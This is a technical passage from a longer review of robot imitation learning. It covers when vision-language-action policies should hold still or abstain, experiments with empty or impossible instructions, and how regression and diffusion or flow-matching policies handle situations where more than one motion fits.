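How readily a cloned driver stops can also depend on chance. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One had more collisions, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop even when there was no threat. The second network was in a sense more cautious, but it had not learned more about danger.

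### Why a raw pause is a poor label for abstaining

A policy that abstains should stop because of something it can detect in its own input. Pauses in demonstrations mostly have other causes.

An operator's hesitation is the closest thing to real doubt in demonstrations. According to *MoMaGen*, people who steer a simulated robot find depth hard to judge, so they often hold the gripper nearly still before a grasp. A careful robot might also stop when unsure of what it sees, but it may have better information than the operator. One of the policies in that paper receives a three-dimensional point cloud from depth cameras, which could give it the distance that the operator was struggling to judge. Training it to pause there would teach it to hesitate because of a limitation it may not have.

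Other pauses come from delay. In *Practice Makes Policies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot collects its own demonstrations and stands idle while a vision-language model computes what it should do. One kind of request, for marking points on the objects, takes 11.3 seconds on average, and the camera image may be clear the whole time. The team removes these idle frames before training, which makes sense because the finished policy doesn't have to wait for that model before each motion.

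The all-zero first actions in BridgeData V2 appeared in every demonstration regardless of the scene, so they could not have been a response to a bad view. A car that stays stopped because its speed is zero is effectively copying its last action. To an observer, both can look the same as a robot that has stopped because it can't see.

Some pauses serve a purpose. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained agents for a simple survival game on recordings in which about half of all steps were no-ops. Some of these were useful, such as waiting in a shelter while hostile creatures were nearby. They removed runs of fewer than 20 no-ops and everything recorded during sleep, but kept the longer waits. No-ops fell to 3.0% of the data, and the agent performed better. However, length is only a rough guide to purpose, since on a robot waiting for a slow vision-language model, the longest pauses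 would be the least useful to learn from.

If engineers kept every pause and labelled it "hold still", the policy would learn to stop at its starting pose and just above objects, usually in good light. It would not learn to stop when the image is black or frozen, because the pauses did not happen under those conditions. Many of the labels would also conflict, because the same view would be labelled "hold still" during a pause and "move" when the pause ended, with nothing in the image to show which was right.

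Deleting pauses loses some information because, as Chen and colleagues point out, pauses often mark the difficult parts of a task. They use idling in failed runs to identify the actions that led to it, then make those actions less likely. This helps a policy get through the difficult parts, but it doesn't teach the policy when to give up.

A good label for abstaining needs a cause the policy can detect and a condition for starting again. A red light provides both, because the driver can see it and it eventually turns green. Similarly, a robot arm might hold still when its camera image goes black and resume when the picture returns. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain such examples, so researchers have to create them, for instance by fine-tuning a policy on invalid inputs paired with a command to hold still.

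## Can a policy be trained or told to hold still when it has no valid task?

Training can make a policy leave everything alone when its instruction is empty or meaningless. In the same tests, training did not make the policy stop when a normal-sounding request was impossible for the robot to carry out, and telling policies not to move did not work.

If policies keep moving because their training data contain no examples of stopping, adding some should help. Jang and colleagues tested this with bad instructions rather than bad images. A robot can easily receive a bad instruction, for instance when speech recognition drops a sentence or picks up part of a nearby conversation.

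### Six policies with nothing to do

The tests used LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. All ten share the same layout, so only the instruction shows which task the user wants. The team tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks) from five model families. Under each main instruction, every checkpoint started from the same 200 arrangements of the objects, and each run lasted up to 300 steps, or about 15 seconds.

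An episode counted as a non-start if the arm moved no more than the allowed five centimetres and touched nothing. None of the 1,200 episodes with an empty instruction was a non-start. Five checkpoints completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. π0.5 had the highest rate, and it put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 episodes. SmolVLA completed a task in 2.5% of episodes, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of 200.

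The instructions "do something" and "xxx" had similar effects. With "do something", SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 episodes, but in those episodes the arm still typically moved 42 centimetres from its starting point.

All six checkpoints started from the same scenes but favoured different tasks, so the default task must depend on training rather than on the kitchen. The usual success rate does not capture this behaviour. With no instruction, one version of GR00T completed the task LIBERO had assigned to the episode only 6.5% of the time, which makes it look almost inactive, but it completed some task 63.0% of the time.

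The policies responded to language, but impossible instructions did not make them hold still. When given the instruction for a different task, two GR00T checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. When given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they moved in all 400 episodes and completed one of the ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0%.

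Policies may rarely pause even when they have a valid task. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), policies with a memory of earlier steps ran 850 undisturbed simulated episodes of two repetitive tasks, and the arm never stayed still for more than two steps in a row.

An obvious safeguard is to block all motion when the instruction is empty. Jang and colleagues worked out the effect of this from their recorded episodes. It would prevent every unrequested task under an empty instruction, but it would not block the instruction "do something", under which π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 episodes.

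### A written warning and an outside check

The simplest remedy the team tried was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the start of every instruction. With this addition, no checkpoint produced a non-start on an empty, neutral or nonsense instruction. Three checkpoints completed more unrequested tasks than they had without it, and SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description. The team tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

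The next remedy was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the software computes one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty instruction, using the same images and random noise. If the distance between the two chunks is above a threshold, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the arm holds still for the whole episode.

To set the threshold, the team computed ten chunks for the same valid instruction with different random noise, for each of 50 starting arrangements. They chose a value larger than 95% of the distances between such chunks. A distance above the threshold therefore means the instruction changed the motion more than random noise usually does.

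For the team's fine-tuned GR00T, the threshold was 1.179. The median distance was 2.670 for ordinary instructions, 0.227 for "do something" and 0.175 for "xxx", so the gate could easily separate ordinary instructions from the other two. The table shows each checkpoint's results. Its non-start column covers empty instructions, "do something" and "xxx", and every figure in it would be zero without the gate.

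| Checkpoint | Completed a task with no instruction | Ordinary success | Ordinary success with warning | Non-starts with gate | Ordinary success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T (NVIDIA's version) | 43.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 99.0–100% | 97.0% |
| GR00T (team's version) | 63.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 66.0–100% | 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 75.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 67.5% |
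| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 95.5% | 82.0% | 96.0–100% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% |

The gate worked on five of the six checkpoints. (It always works for an empty instruction, because the two chunks are then identical.) With π0.5, it wrongly let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary instructions it blocked came mostly from three tasks, one of which was π0.5's default. Blocking the default task makes sense, since requesting it should produce much the same motion as giving no request.

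The gate can only act at the start, because by step 75 the robot is usually handling something and its next motion depends little on the instruction. For the team's version of GR00T, 94.6% of the chunk pairs for different valid instructions were within the threshold by then, so a gate that kept checking would stop the robot partway through valid tasks.

An impossible request such as "paint the cabinet red" would probably also pass the gate, because it may change the first motion as much as a valid instruction does. The gate detects whether the words affect the motion, not whether the robot can do what they describe.

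### Adding examples of holding still

The third remedy tests the missing-examples explanation directly. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations. In 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and the recorded action with a command to hold still. They did this with three random seeds. The control was the team's version of GR00T in the table, which had the same training without the replacements.

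The three new policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", and they touched nothing in at least 98% of them. The control completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of such episodes. On ordinary instructions, the new policies succeeded 91.5% to 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the control. A modest number of examples therefore stopped the policies from doing unrequested tasks with almost no loss of success on ordinary instructions, which is good evidence that missing examples were a large part of the problem.

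The arm still drifted because the policies output small shifts instead of exact zeros, which added up over 300 steps. Across these inputs and six neutral sentences absent from the training data, such as "the coffee is hot", the non-start rate was 87.5% to 100% for one seed, 25.0% to 81.0% for another and 1.0% to 57.0% for the third.

These percentages exaggerate the difference between seeds, because the drift in many episodes was close to the five-centimetre limit. The median drift was 2.6 to 3.4 centimetres for the best seed and 4.8 to 8.1 for the worst, depending on the input. A drifting arm is much less alarming than one that turns on the stove, but it could still knock over a full glass. Rounding very small commands down to zero would stop the drift but might make ordinary motion less precise. Chen and colleagues attribute the same loss of precision to deleting small actions from demonstrations.

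The policies failed more seriously when asked for objects that were not there, as in "pick up the banana and put it in the sink". All three moved in every episode and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of them. The control did so in 63.5%, so the hold-still examples had not helped.

A network can recognise "xxx" or "the coffee is hot" as a non-task from the words alone. To reject the banana request, it has to compare the words with the image, and none of the added examples required that. Missing examples may still be the explanation here, but the added ones would have to include sensible requests that don't fit the scene. The experiment covered only one model in one simulated kitchen, and three seeds are too few to tell how often this training keeps an arm in place.

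### Failing a task without giving up on it

A robot that doesn't complete an impossible request may look as if it refused, so *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) checks whether the robot actually stopped trying. It uses 1,413 faulty versions of LIBERO instructions, which contradict themselves, mention absent objects, misstate where objects are, or require something physically impossible.

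They tested each instruction on eight VLAs from five starting positions, with and without an added request to check that the task made sense. They paired each run with one in which the same model received the valid instruction from the same position. This let them compare the two paths and limit the failure analysis to cases where the model could do the valid task.

Without the added request, the models completed 78.7% to 99.0% of the valid tasks. With faulty instructions, they still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of runs. Completing the original task isn't always wrong, since most people asked for the bowl to the left of the plate would hand over the one on the right if it were the only bowl.

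The failures are more informative. To measure stopping, the team computed

suppression = 1 − (average command size with the faulty instruction ÷ average command size with the valid one)

and set negative values to zero. A robot that held still throughout would score 100%. In runs where a model failed with the faulty instruction but had succeeded with the valid one, average suppression was only 13.3% to 37.0%, depending on the model. The gripper still approached the original target, covering on average 59% to 74% of the distance that it covered in the valid run.

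Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. It occurred in all eight models, but it doesn't describe every failure, since individual runs varied widely. In an example from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood.

Adding a request to check the task did not consistently help. It lowered π0-FAST's completion of the original task by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was faulty, but by 38.8 points when it was valid. The extra words seem to have disrupted the policy in general rather than making it more selective.

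### Why the same approach works better on models that answer in words

Written instructions to abstain have a much larger effect on vision-language models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tests them as robot planners on 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images. The right response to every instruction is to decline or ask for clarification. For example, a robot with only a camera and a gripper can't tell whether an orange smells bad.

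By default, the planners usually did not abstain. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robot planning, on 16.5%. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description, because the planners tended to guess which one the user meant. Longer reasoning made models in the GPT-5.4 family abstain less, perhaps because it gave them more chance to invent a workaround.

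A system prompt that presented abstaining as a valid response raised the abstention rate on 1,000 of the instructions from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

However, a planner that declined every request would score 100% on this benchmark. *Semantic Flip* (2026) found that, on questions about indoor scenes, a detailed prompt led a Qwen model to decline 95% of the unanswerable questions but also 87% of the answerable ones.

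Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, measured both kinds of error. They had models sort pictures into ten categories, such as cat or automobile, and added an instruction to answer "unknown" if a picture was too ambiguous. As the pictures became noisier, the models answered "unknown" more often, and they were more accurate on the pictures they did classify than they had been without the instruction.

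The same approach worked for clear pictures of things outside the ten categories. GPT-4o mini rejected 97.4% of these, and 96.4% of its rejections were correct. It did much worse with ECGs mixed with random line drawings. It rejected all the drawings, but only 36.0% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected roughly 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. With ambiguous pictures of galaxies, the option to abstain hardly improved accuracy for any model. Prompting apparently works when the model can already tell that something is wrong with the picture.

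A warning does not stop a VLA, even though the VLA may contain a similar vision-language model. One likely reason is that a language model has often produced the word "unknown" in training, whereas robot training rarely connects any sentence with the particular motor commands for holding still. Robot training also pairs nearly every sentence with a task, which would explain why the policies treated the warning as one more task description.

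If so, the network may contain useful information that never reaches its output. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained vision-language models to turn internal signs that a question is answerable into an explicit choice between answering and abstaining. This made their choices substantially more accurate without making them refuse too often. A similar explicit choice might also help a VLA. Hou and colleagues cite one project that trained a VLA to detect false premises and reply with a clarification or correction before acting.

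### Giving up too early

Adding an output for "I can't do this" raises the problem of when to use it. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look for objects in scanned buildings. It paired each ordinary request with one for a plausible object that wasn't in the room. For example, "turn off the exhaust fan" in a laundry room became "sit on the stool". The agent could move, stop at an object or output NOT-FOUND.

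The team found that an agent trained by imitation tends to output NOT-FOUND before it has searched properly. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the training examples don't mark when a search is complete. The operator's pause above a cup presents the same problem.

DUET, a navigation network with the extra output, reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. It both reached the room and made the right final decision in 33.8% of episodes. Its routes covered 69.5% of the objects in the room, which is consistent with giving up early. Some of the wrong decisions must have had other causes.

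The team's own system, ROAM, uses a trained network to reach the room and then a language model to direct the search. It observed 82.1% of the objects and raised the rate of reaching the room and deciding correctly to 37.6%. A version with a stronger language model reached 41.4%, a modest improvement, but its searches were more than twice as long.

ROAM also sometimes reported NOT-FOUND when the object existed. In 55.7% of these errors it had never reached the right room, and in another 31.0% it failed to recognise the object. Better navigation and vision might therefore prevent more false reports than a better rule for giving up would.

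### The missing experiment with bad images

The tests of motion policies in this section changed the instruction or removed an object but left the camera images clear, so they don't show whether a policy can learn to hold still when the image is black, frozen or full of glare.

Training a policy to reject bad instructions probably wouldn't be enough to make it hold still when its images are invalid. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 12,000 examples, half of which taught it to reject false questions about valid images. On valid questions about invalid images, the model's score for answering without visual support (lower is better) then rose from 0.447 to 0.739. Training designed for invalid images brought the score down to 0.061. This was one training run of a question-answering model, but it suggests that rejecting false questions and recognizing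 invalid images are separate skills.

The closest work on robots is the gate in *Semantic Flip*, which can reject a navigation target before the robot moves. Its training examples include videos from which software has erased the object the request refers to. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable requests, the gate scored 0.956 on a measure that combines missed and false refusals, where 1 is perfect. But the erased videos still look clear, and the gate is separate from the system that produces the motion.

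No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a motion policy to hold still on degraded images. Researchers usually try to keep the robot working instead, as Suh and colleagues did with blackout training.

Their block-in-bowl task would be a good starting point. The real-robot policies trained on 19,346 frames without artificial blackouts, and the team has already measured how they behave with each camera fault. An experimenter could black out some of those frames and replace their demonstrated actions with a hold command that leaves the gripper as it is.

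It is harder to decide which images should have that label. The policy with proprioception usually succeeded with the scene camera black, so always stopping then would prevent those successes. Stopping when the wrist camera was black would not prevent any, because the policy never succeeded under that fault. One reasonable rule would be to label a fault "hold" only if the ordinary policy usually fails under it.

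Frozen images are harder to handle because each frame looks valid. If the policy receives only the current image, the same image would be labelled "move" in one sample and "hold" in another. To distinguish the two cases, the policy would need earlier frames, or joint readings that no longer match the arm's position in the image.

The tests would have to include faults that were not in the training data. A policy trained on black frames might ignore fog or a hand over the lens, much as the fine-tuned GR00T ignored the missing banana. Clear and slightly blurred images would show how often the robot stops unnecessarily. Some faults should begin while the gripper is holding something, and some should end before the episode does, to check that the robot starts again. Because results differed widely between seeds in the GR00T experiment, one training run would not be enough.

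The results would need to be compared with those of a policy trained on the same black frames but with the original actions, and with those of a simple check, outside the policy, that sends a hold command. A few lines of code can detect a completely black image, so training is more likely to be worthwhile for glare, fog and partial obstruction. Even then, restoring the image may be the better first step if enough of the scene is still visible. Fang and colleagues' network restores both camera images in 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time π0.5 takes to compute an action chunk.

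## What does a policy do when two different motions fit the same image?

When two different motions fit the same image, a regression policy tends to output a motion between them, which may be worse than either. A generative policy picks one of the two, more or less at random. Neither response is a form of caution, because the demonstrations do not show whether both motions were safe or only one was.

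Two different motions can fit the same image even when the camera works and the instruction is clear. If some operators steered the arm round a box on the left and others on the right, the recordings pair nearly identical images with different actions. Researchers call each cluster of similar actions a mode. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that a task has several modes only at certain decision points. Once the arm is well round the left side, it usually has only one sensible way to continue.

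### Why regression aims for the middle

Suppose the policy outputs a single number, the arm's sideways position as it reaches the box. At −1 the arm passes on the left, at +1 it passes on the right, and anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5 it hits the box.

For a given image, let a be the demonstrated action, μ the average demonstrated action and â the policy's output. The expected squared error is

E[(â − a)²] = (â − μ)² + Var(a)

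Var(a) depends only on the demonstrations, so training on squared error can reduce only the other term. That term is zero when â equals μ, so training pushes the policy's output towards the mean. If operators went left and right equally often, the mean is 0 and the arm drives into the box, which no operator did. If they went right 70% of the time, the mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and the arm still hits the box.

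When the demonstrations are split 50/50 between −1 and +1, an output of 0 is always 1 away from the demonstrated action, so its expected squared error is 1. A policy that chose −1 or +1 at random would match the demonstration half the time and miss by 2 the other half, for an expected squared error of (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2. The random policy would have twice the loss even though it always clears the box and the policy that outputs 0 always crashes.

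Some policies train on absolute error, |â − a|, instead. Moving the output slightly to the right reduces the error for every demonstrated action further right and raises it for every one further left. The best output is therefore the median, with equal shares of the demonstrations on either side. At 70/30 the median is +1, a safe detour. At 50/50 every output from −1 to +1 has the same expected error, so the loss doesn't favor a detour over hitting the box.

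The median can also fail when an action consists of several numbers, because the loss is lowest when each number is at its own median. Gao and colleagues warn that these medians can combine into an invalid chunk. Suppose a third of operators go left, a third go right and a third lift the arm over the box. The sideways positions are −1, +1 and 0, with a median of 0. The heights are 0, 0 and 1, also with a median of 0. Together, these medians send the arm straight at the box at table height.

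Averaging does little harm when the demonstrations agree. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained OpenVLA to minimize absolute error on demonstrations with one consistent strategy per task. The paper suggests that this loss may help by smoothing out noise but may struggle when several actions are valid.

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, measured the harm on a simple test where the demonstrations disagree. Each image contains one or more toy shapes, and the network has to output a point inside any of them. A point midway between two shapes may be inside neither. On seven test images, the average distance to the nearest shape was 4.02 for regression and 0.68 for a diffusion model. They also note that a regression network may in practice settle on one mode instead of the exact mean.

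### Outputs that can represent both sides

A policy can output a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) instead of a single number. For the 50/50 box, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the robot executes only the mean, it does the same thing as a regression policy. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) gives the example of a car that drives straight where it should turn left or right. Drawing a random value from the curve instead would not help much, since about 38% of draws would hit the box.

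A mixture model combines several bell curves, so it can put one on each motion. *Diffusion Policy* notes that the number of curves is hard to choose. Mixtures can also be difficult to train on images. In a simulated block-pushing task, *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) found that a mixture policy succeeded every time when it received the exact positions of the objects, but only 10% of the time when it received images, compared with 87% for plain regression on images.

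Policies that output actions as tokens, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, divide the range of each number in the action into bins and assign every bin a probability. The bins at −1 and +1 can each get about half the probability, with almost none in the bins between them. Always taking the most probable token then commits the robot to one side. When an action needs several tokens, RT-2 and OpenVLA generate them in order, so each can depend on the earlier ones. Choosing the tokens independently could combine part of a left detour with part of a right one.

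An energy-based policy, which Florence and colleagues call an implicit policy, scores each pairing of an image and a possible action. Training lowers the score of demonstrated actions and raises the score of randomly generated alternatives. To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest score. In the box example, scores would be low around each of the two motions and higher between them.

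Florence and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to push a block into a fixture with one millimetre of tolerance. The energy-based policy scored 83.3% and regression scored 6.7%, counting a partial insertion as half a success. This influential result is not clean evidence about mode averaging, because Florence and colleagues attribute the difference to the task's abrupt changes in motion. The arm has to nudge the block just far enough and then stop, and a regression network tends to smooth over such changes even when there is only one right action.

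Two of their other tasks support this reading. When the arm had to push a red block and then a green one, the energy-based policy scored 85.0% and regression 35.0%. When the demonstrations used either order, which creates more modes, the gap narrowed to 88.3% against 55.0%. (There were also 410 demonstrations instead of 95, so the order was not the only difference.)

Energy-based policies later proved hard to train. *Diffusion Policy* found that the policies' training error spiked and their success rate fluctuated. On a real task of pushing a T-shaped block, the best energy-based policy never succeeded, while a diffusion policy succeeded 95% of the time. Pauses that the team had left in the demonstrations contributed to the energy-based policy's failures.

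### How a generative policy turns noise into an action

Flow matching is the method that π0 and π0.5 use to generate motion. During training, the software takes a demonstrated action a and a random number ε from a bell curve centred on 0, and mixes them:

x = σε + (1 − σ)a

Here σ is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. The network receives x, σ and the image, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the action to the noise. The loss is squared error again, but it does not lead the policy to average the two motions.

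To produce an action, the policy starts from pure noise, with σ = 1. If it takes ten steps, each one subtracts a tenth of the network's prediction from x and lowers σ by 0.1. In the 50/50 box example, it is possible to calculate what a perfectly trained network would do. Each step moves x part of the way towards

m = tanh((1 − σ)x ÷ σ²)

which is the average of −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the current x. (The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1.) The first step covers a tenth of the distance to m, the second a ninth, and so on until the last covers all of it. These are four of the ten steps from a starting value of 0.5:

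| Share of noise, σ | x before the step | Estimated action, m | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first x is pure noise and carries no information about the side, so the estimate is the overall mean and x drifts towards the box. Once there is less noise, a positive x is much more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the estimate moves to the right and x follows it to a safe detour. If x started at −0.5, the steps would be mirrored and x would end at −1, so the random starting noise determines which way the arm goes.

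A diffusion policy works in much the same way. In *Diffusion Policy*, the network predicts the noise in the current sample, and the policy removes part of it at each step. The policy also adds a little new noise, which can still move the sample from one side to the other. Ten steps took about 0.1 seconds on a real robot. Both kinds of policy refine all the numbers in a chunk together, so its actions can belong to the same detour.

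A policy that can represent several modes may not keep them after training. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports policies that nearly always chose one direction after balanced training. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found single clusters of actions even where two routes were equally good.

Random variation does not guarantee good control either. Machado and Antonelo tested driving policies in a simulated town without showing them a planned route. The best saved version of their regression policy repeated a single path and covered 124.9 distance units on average, while the best diffusion policy varied its path but covered only 51.9. In a town absent from the training data, the diffusion policy went further, covering 165.7 units to the regression policy's 70.6. Adding a regression loss to the diffusion policy's training raised its distance to 304.7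 units in the first town and 384.0 in the second.

### A harmless choice and a real ambiguity

So far, both ways round the box have been clear. Now suppose a pane of glass blocks the left side in half the recordings and the right side in the other half, and that it doesn't show up in the camera image. The operators stood next to the table, where they could see the glass, and always took the open side.

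The recordings contain the same images as before, and again half the actions go left and half go right. In general, the probability of an action a given an image o is

p(a|o) = Σₛ p(s|o) p(a|s,o)

where s stands for whatever the image does not show. With no glass, operators choose freely, so the probability of going left is 0.5. With the glass, the left side is open half the time, and operators then always take it. They never take it otherwise. The probability of going left is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 0.5.

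A policy trained on these images and actions therefore learns the same distribution whether the choice was harmless or one side was blocked. With a larger network or more recordings of the same kind, it would only learn that distribution more accurately. The spread of its samples would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general version of this. If a teacher acts on information that the learner lacks, the best imitator reproduces the teacher's action probabilities averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner. (This averages probabilities, not actions, so it preserves both modes.)

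In one of their examples, an agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there. The imitator steps left or right with equal probability until it happens to get near an end. The best plan for the imitator is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the teacher never needed to do this.

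*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that human demonstrators often have much richer sensory information than the robot. If a person steers around an obstacle that the robot's sensors don't detect, the robot may learn to make the same detour when nothing is there.

The table compares three kinds of output when 70% of demonstrations go right. In the column with the glass, the right side is open in 70% of scenes.

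| Output | Sideways position | Collisions, both sides open | Collisions, one side blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Median | +1 | 0% | 30% |
| Random sample | +1 (70%) or −1 (30%) | 0% | 42% |

Sampling solves the problem when both sides are open, but if glass blocks one side, sampling commits the robot to a guess. If the right side is the open one 70% of the time and the policy samples in that proportion, the robot guesses wrong 42% of the time, compared with 30% if it always went to the right. If each side is equally likely to be the open one, it guesses wrong half the time.

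Hedging requires some estimate of the harm that each motion could do, and squared error measures only the distance to the demonstrated actions, so predicting the mean is not hedging. If some operators approach a cup at 10 centimetres per second and others at 30, the mean of 20 is probably fine because speeds in between also work, but with the box, the positions in between are dangerous.

Averaging can make a policy look cautious by accident. If its commands are sideways shifts instead of positions, equal shifts to the left and right average to zero, and the arm stays where it is. If 70% of the shifts were to the right and 30% to the left, the same policy would move slowly to the right, whether or not that side was open.

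To tell the two situations apart, the robot needs information that reveals the glass, such as a view from another camera. Another approach is to limit the demonstrators to what the robot can see, so that they face the same uncertainty. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested this idea in a small maze. An imitator with a limited view could not learn the best policy from an expert who always saw the goal, but it quickly learned it from an expert with the same limited view. In the box example, an expert with the robot's view might look round the corner before choosing a side, and the recordings would then show the robot how to do the same.

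### Changing sides between predictions

A policy that samples has to choose more than once. Each new prediction starts from fresh noise, so a robot that has begun to go left may get a plan to go right a moment later. If the robot makes five independent 50/50 choices on its way to the box, all five agree only 1 time in 16. (The chance that five choices match the first is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½.)

In practice the choices are not fully independent, because once the arm has moved some way to the left, the image shows it there, and most demonstrations from that position continue left. The danger is greatest near the start, when both routes still fit the image.

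Action chunks reduce the number of times the policy chooses a side. Suppose the arm needs 50 actions to get past the box. If it executes ten from each chunk, it chooses five times. If it executes 25, it chooses twice, and the two choices agree half the time. If it executes all 50 from one chunk, it never changes sides. *Diffusion Policy* illustrates the benefit with the T-shaped block, which the robot can approach from either side. The diffusion policy stayed on one side throughout each run, while an earlier method that did not keep its actions consistent over time failed to commit to either.

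Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, explain this in terms of the operator's hidden strategy, such as a preference for the left hand, which lasts for many steps but does not appear in the current image. A longer chunk preserves the strategy because the later actions follow from the earlier ones, but it also makes the robot slower to respond to anything unexpected. They show mathematically that no single execution horizon is best for every task. In the tests for *Diffusion Policy*, a horizon of eight steps worked best for most tasks. *ODE Policy* (2026) notes that executing a whole chunk often works better than recomputing after every action, although conventional control engineers usually expect faster feedback to help.

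The robot can still change sides where one chunk ends and the next begins. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) illustrates this with a chunk that goes above an obstacle and a newer one that goes below it. Jumping from one to the other requires a very high acceleration. Blending them reduces the acceleration but brings back mode averaging, because the blended path can run between the two, where the obstacle is.

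Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, measured these effects for π0.5 on ten long simulated tasks. The policy predicted 50 actions at a time and the robot executed ten of them. Jerk was about twice as high at the joins between chunks as elsewhere (0.195 against 0.094). Some of the extra jerk comes from chunks that agree on the direction but start from slightly different positions, rather than from a change of mode. Averaging overlapping chunks cut the jerk at the joins to 0.031, but success fell from 94.8% to 82.7%. This method also ran the policy after every action, so the averaging may not account for the whole drop.

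A better remedy is to make each new chunk agree with what remains of the old one. Zhan and colleagues nudge the new chunk towards the old plan at every sampling step. This reduced jerk where chunks meet by 28%, with a success rate of 95.7%. Liu and colleagues instead sample many candidate chunks and favour those close to the previous plan. They also favour candidates that look more like a well-trained policy's output than a weaker one's.

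Consistency helps when both sides are open, but it can do harm if the robot has started towards the glass. If the pane comes into view halfway, the robot should change sides, but a long chunk or a strong pull towards the old plan delays the switch. Black and colleagues' method allows some revision by fixing only the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready, then giving the old plan less and less weight. The robot can then change course if the new image shows the glass, but if the glass stays invisible, it continues with its first guess.

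## Do trained diffusion policies keep several options open?

Trained diffusion policies mostly don't keep several options open. On the usual robot benchmarks, a trained diffusion or flow-matching policy produces much the same motion for the same image, whatever random noise it starts from. Most recorded images come with only one action, and the policy learns that action, even though the noise could in theory decide which way the arm goes round the box.

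This conflicts with the common explanation that generative policies work because they represent several modes, whereas regression averages them. If that explanation were right, the policy would contain the alternatives, and software could look for them before the robot committed to one.

### The same network with and without noise

Pan and colleagues tested the account on 28 benchmarks. They suspected that earlier comparisons had confused the effect of the policy type with the effect of the network, because the diffusion policies had large modern networks and the regression policies often did not. So they gave both the same network. To turn a flow-matching policy into a regression policy, they fixed its noise input at zero and trained it to output the demonstrated action in one step. They ran this comparison on three network designs of about 20 million parameters each, and on π0 fine-tuned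 on LIBERO.

Most of flow matching's advantage over regression disappeared. It beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, and those needed precision rather than a choice between routes. There was no substantial gap on the T-shaped block task, even though it allows two routes. On LIBERO's longest tasks, π0 succeeded 81.6% of the time with flow matching and 78.0% with regression. On another LIBERO set, regression did slightly better.

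The team then looked for the modes directly. They stopped the simulation at moments when the choice should be most open, such as when the gripper is on the T's axis of symmetry and either side would do, or at the start of a kitchen task that allows several first steps. From each of these moments they drew many actions. The actions formed a single cluster every time, and with the T-shaped block they all went to the same side. (For the kitchen, the team had to squash many-dimensional actions into a flat picture, which can distort distances, so this evidence is weaker.)

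They also had the robot execute the mean of 64 samples instead of a single sample. Success rates fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 with the T-shaped block, from 0.99 to 0.97 in the kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a task that requires very exact positioning. By contrast, if a policy in the box example sent half its samples to −1 and half to +1, the mean of 64 samples would typically be within about 0.125 of zero, and the arm would almost always hit the box. The test could miss a choice that is open only briefly, because one bad chunk at the axis of symmetry may push the gripper off it, and the next image then favours one side.

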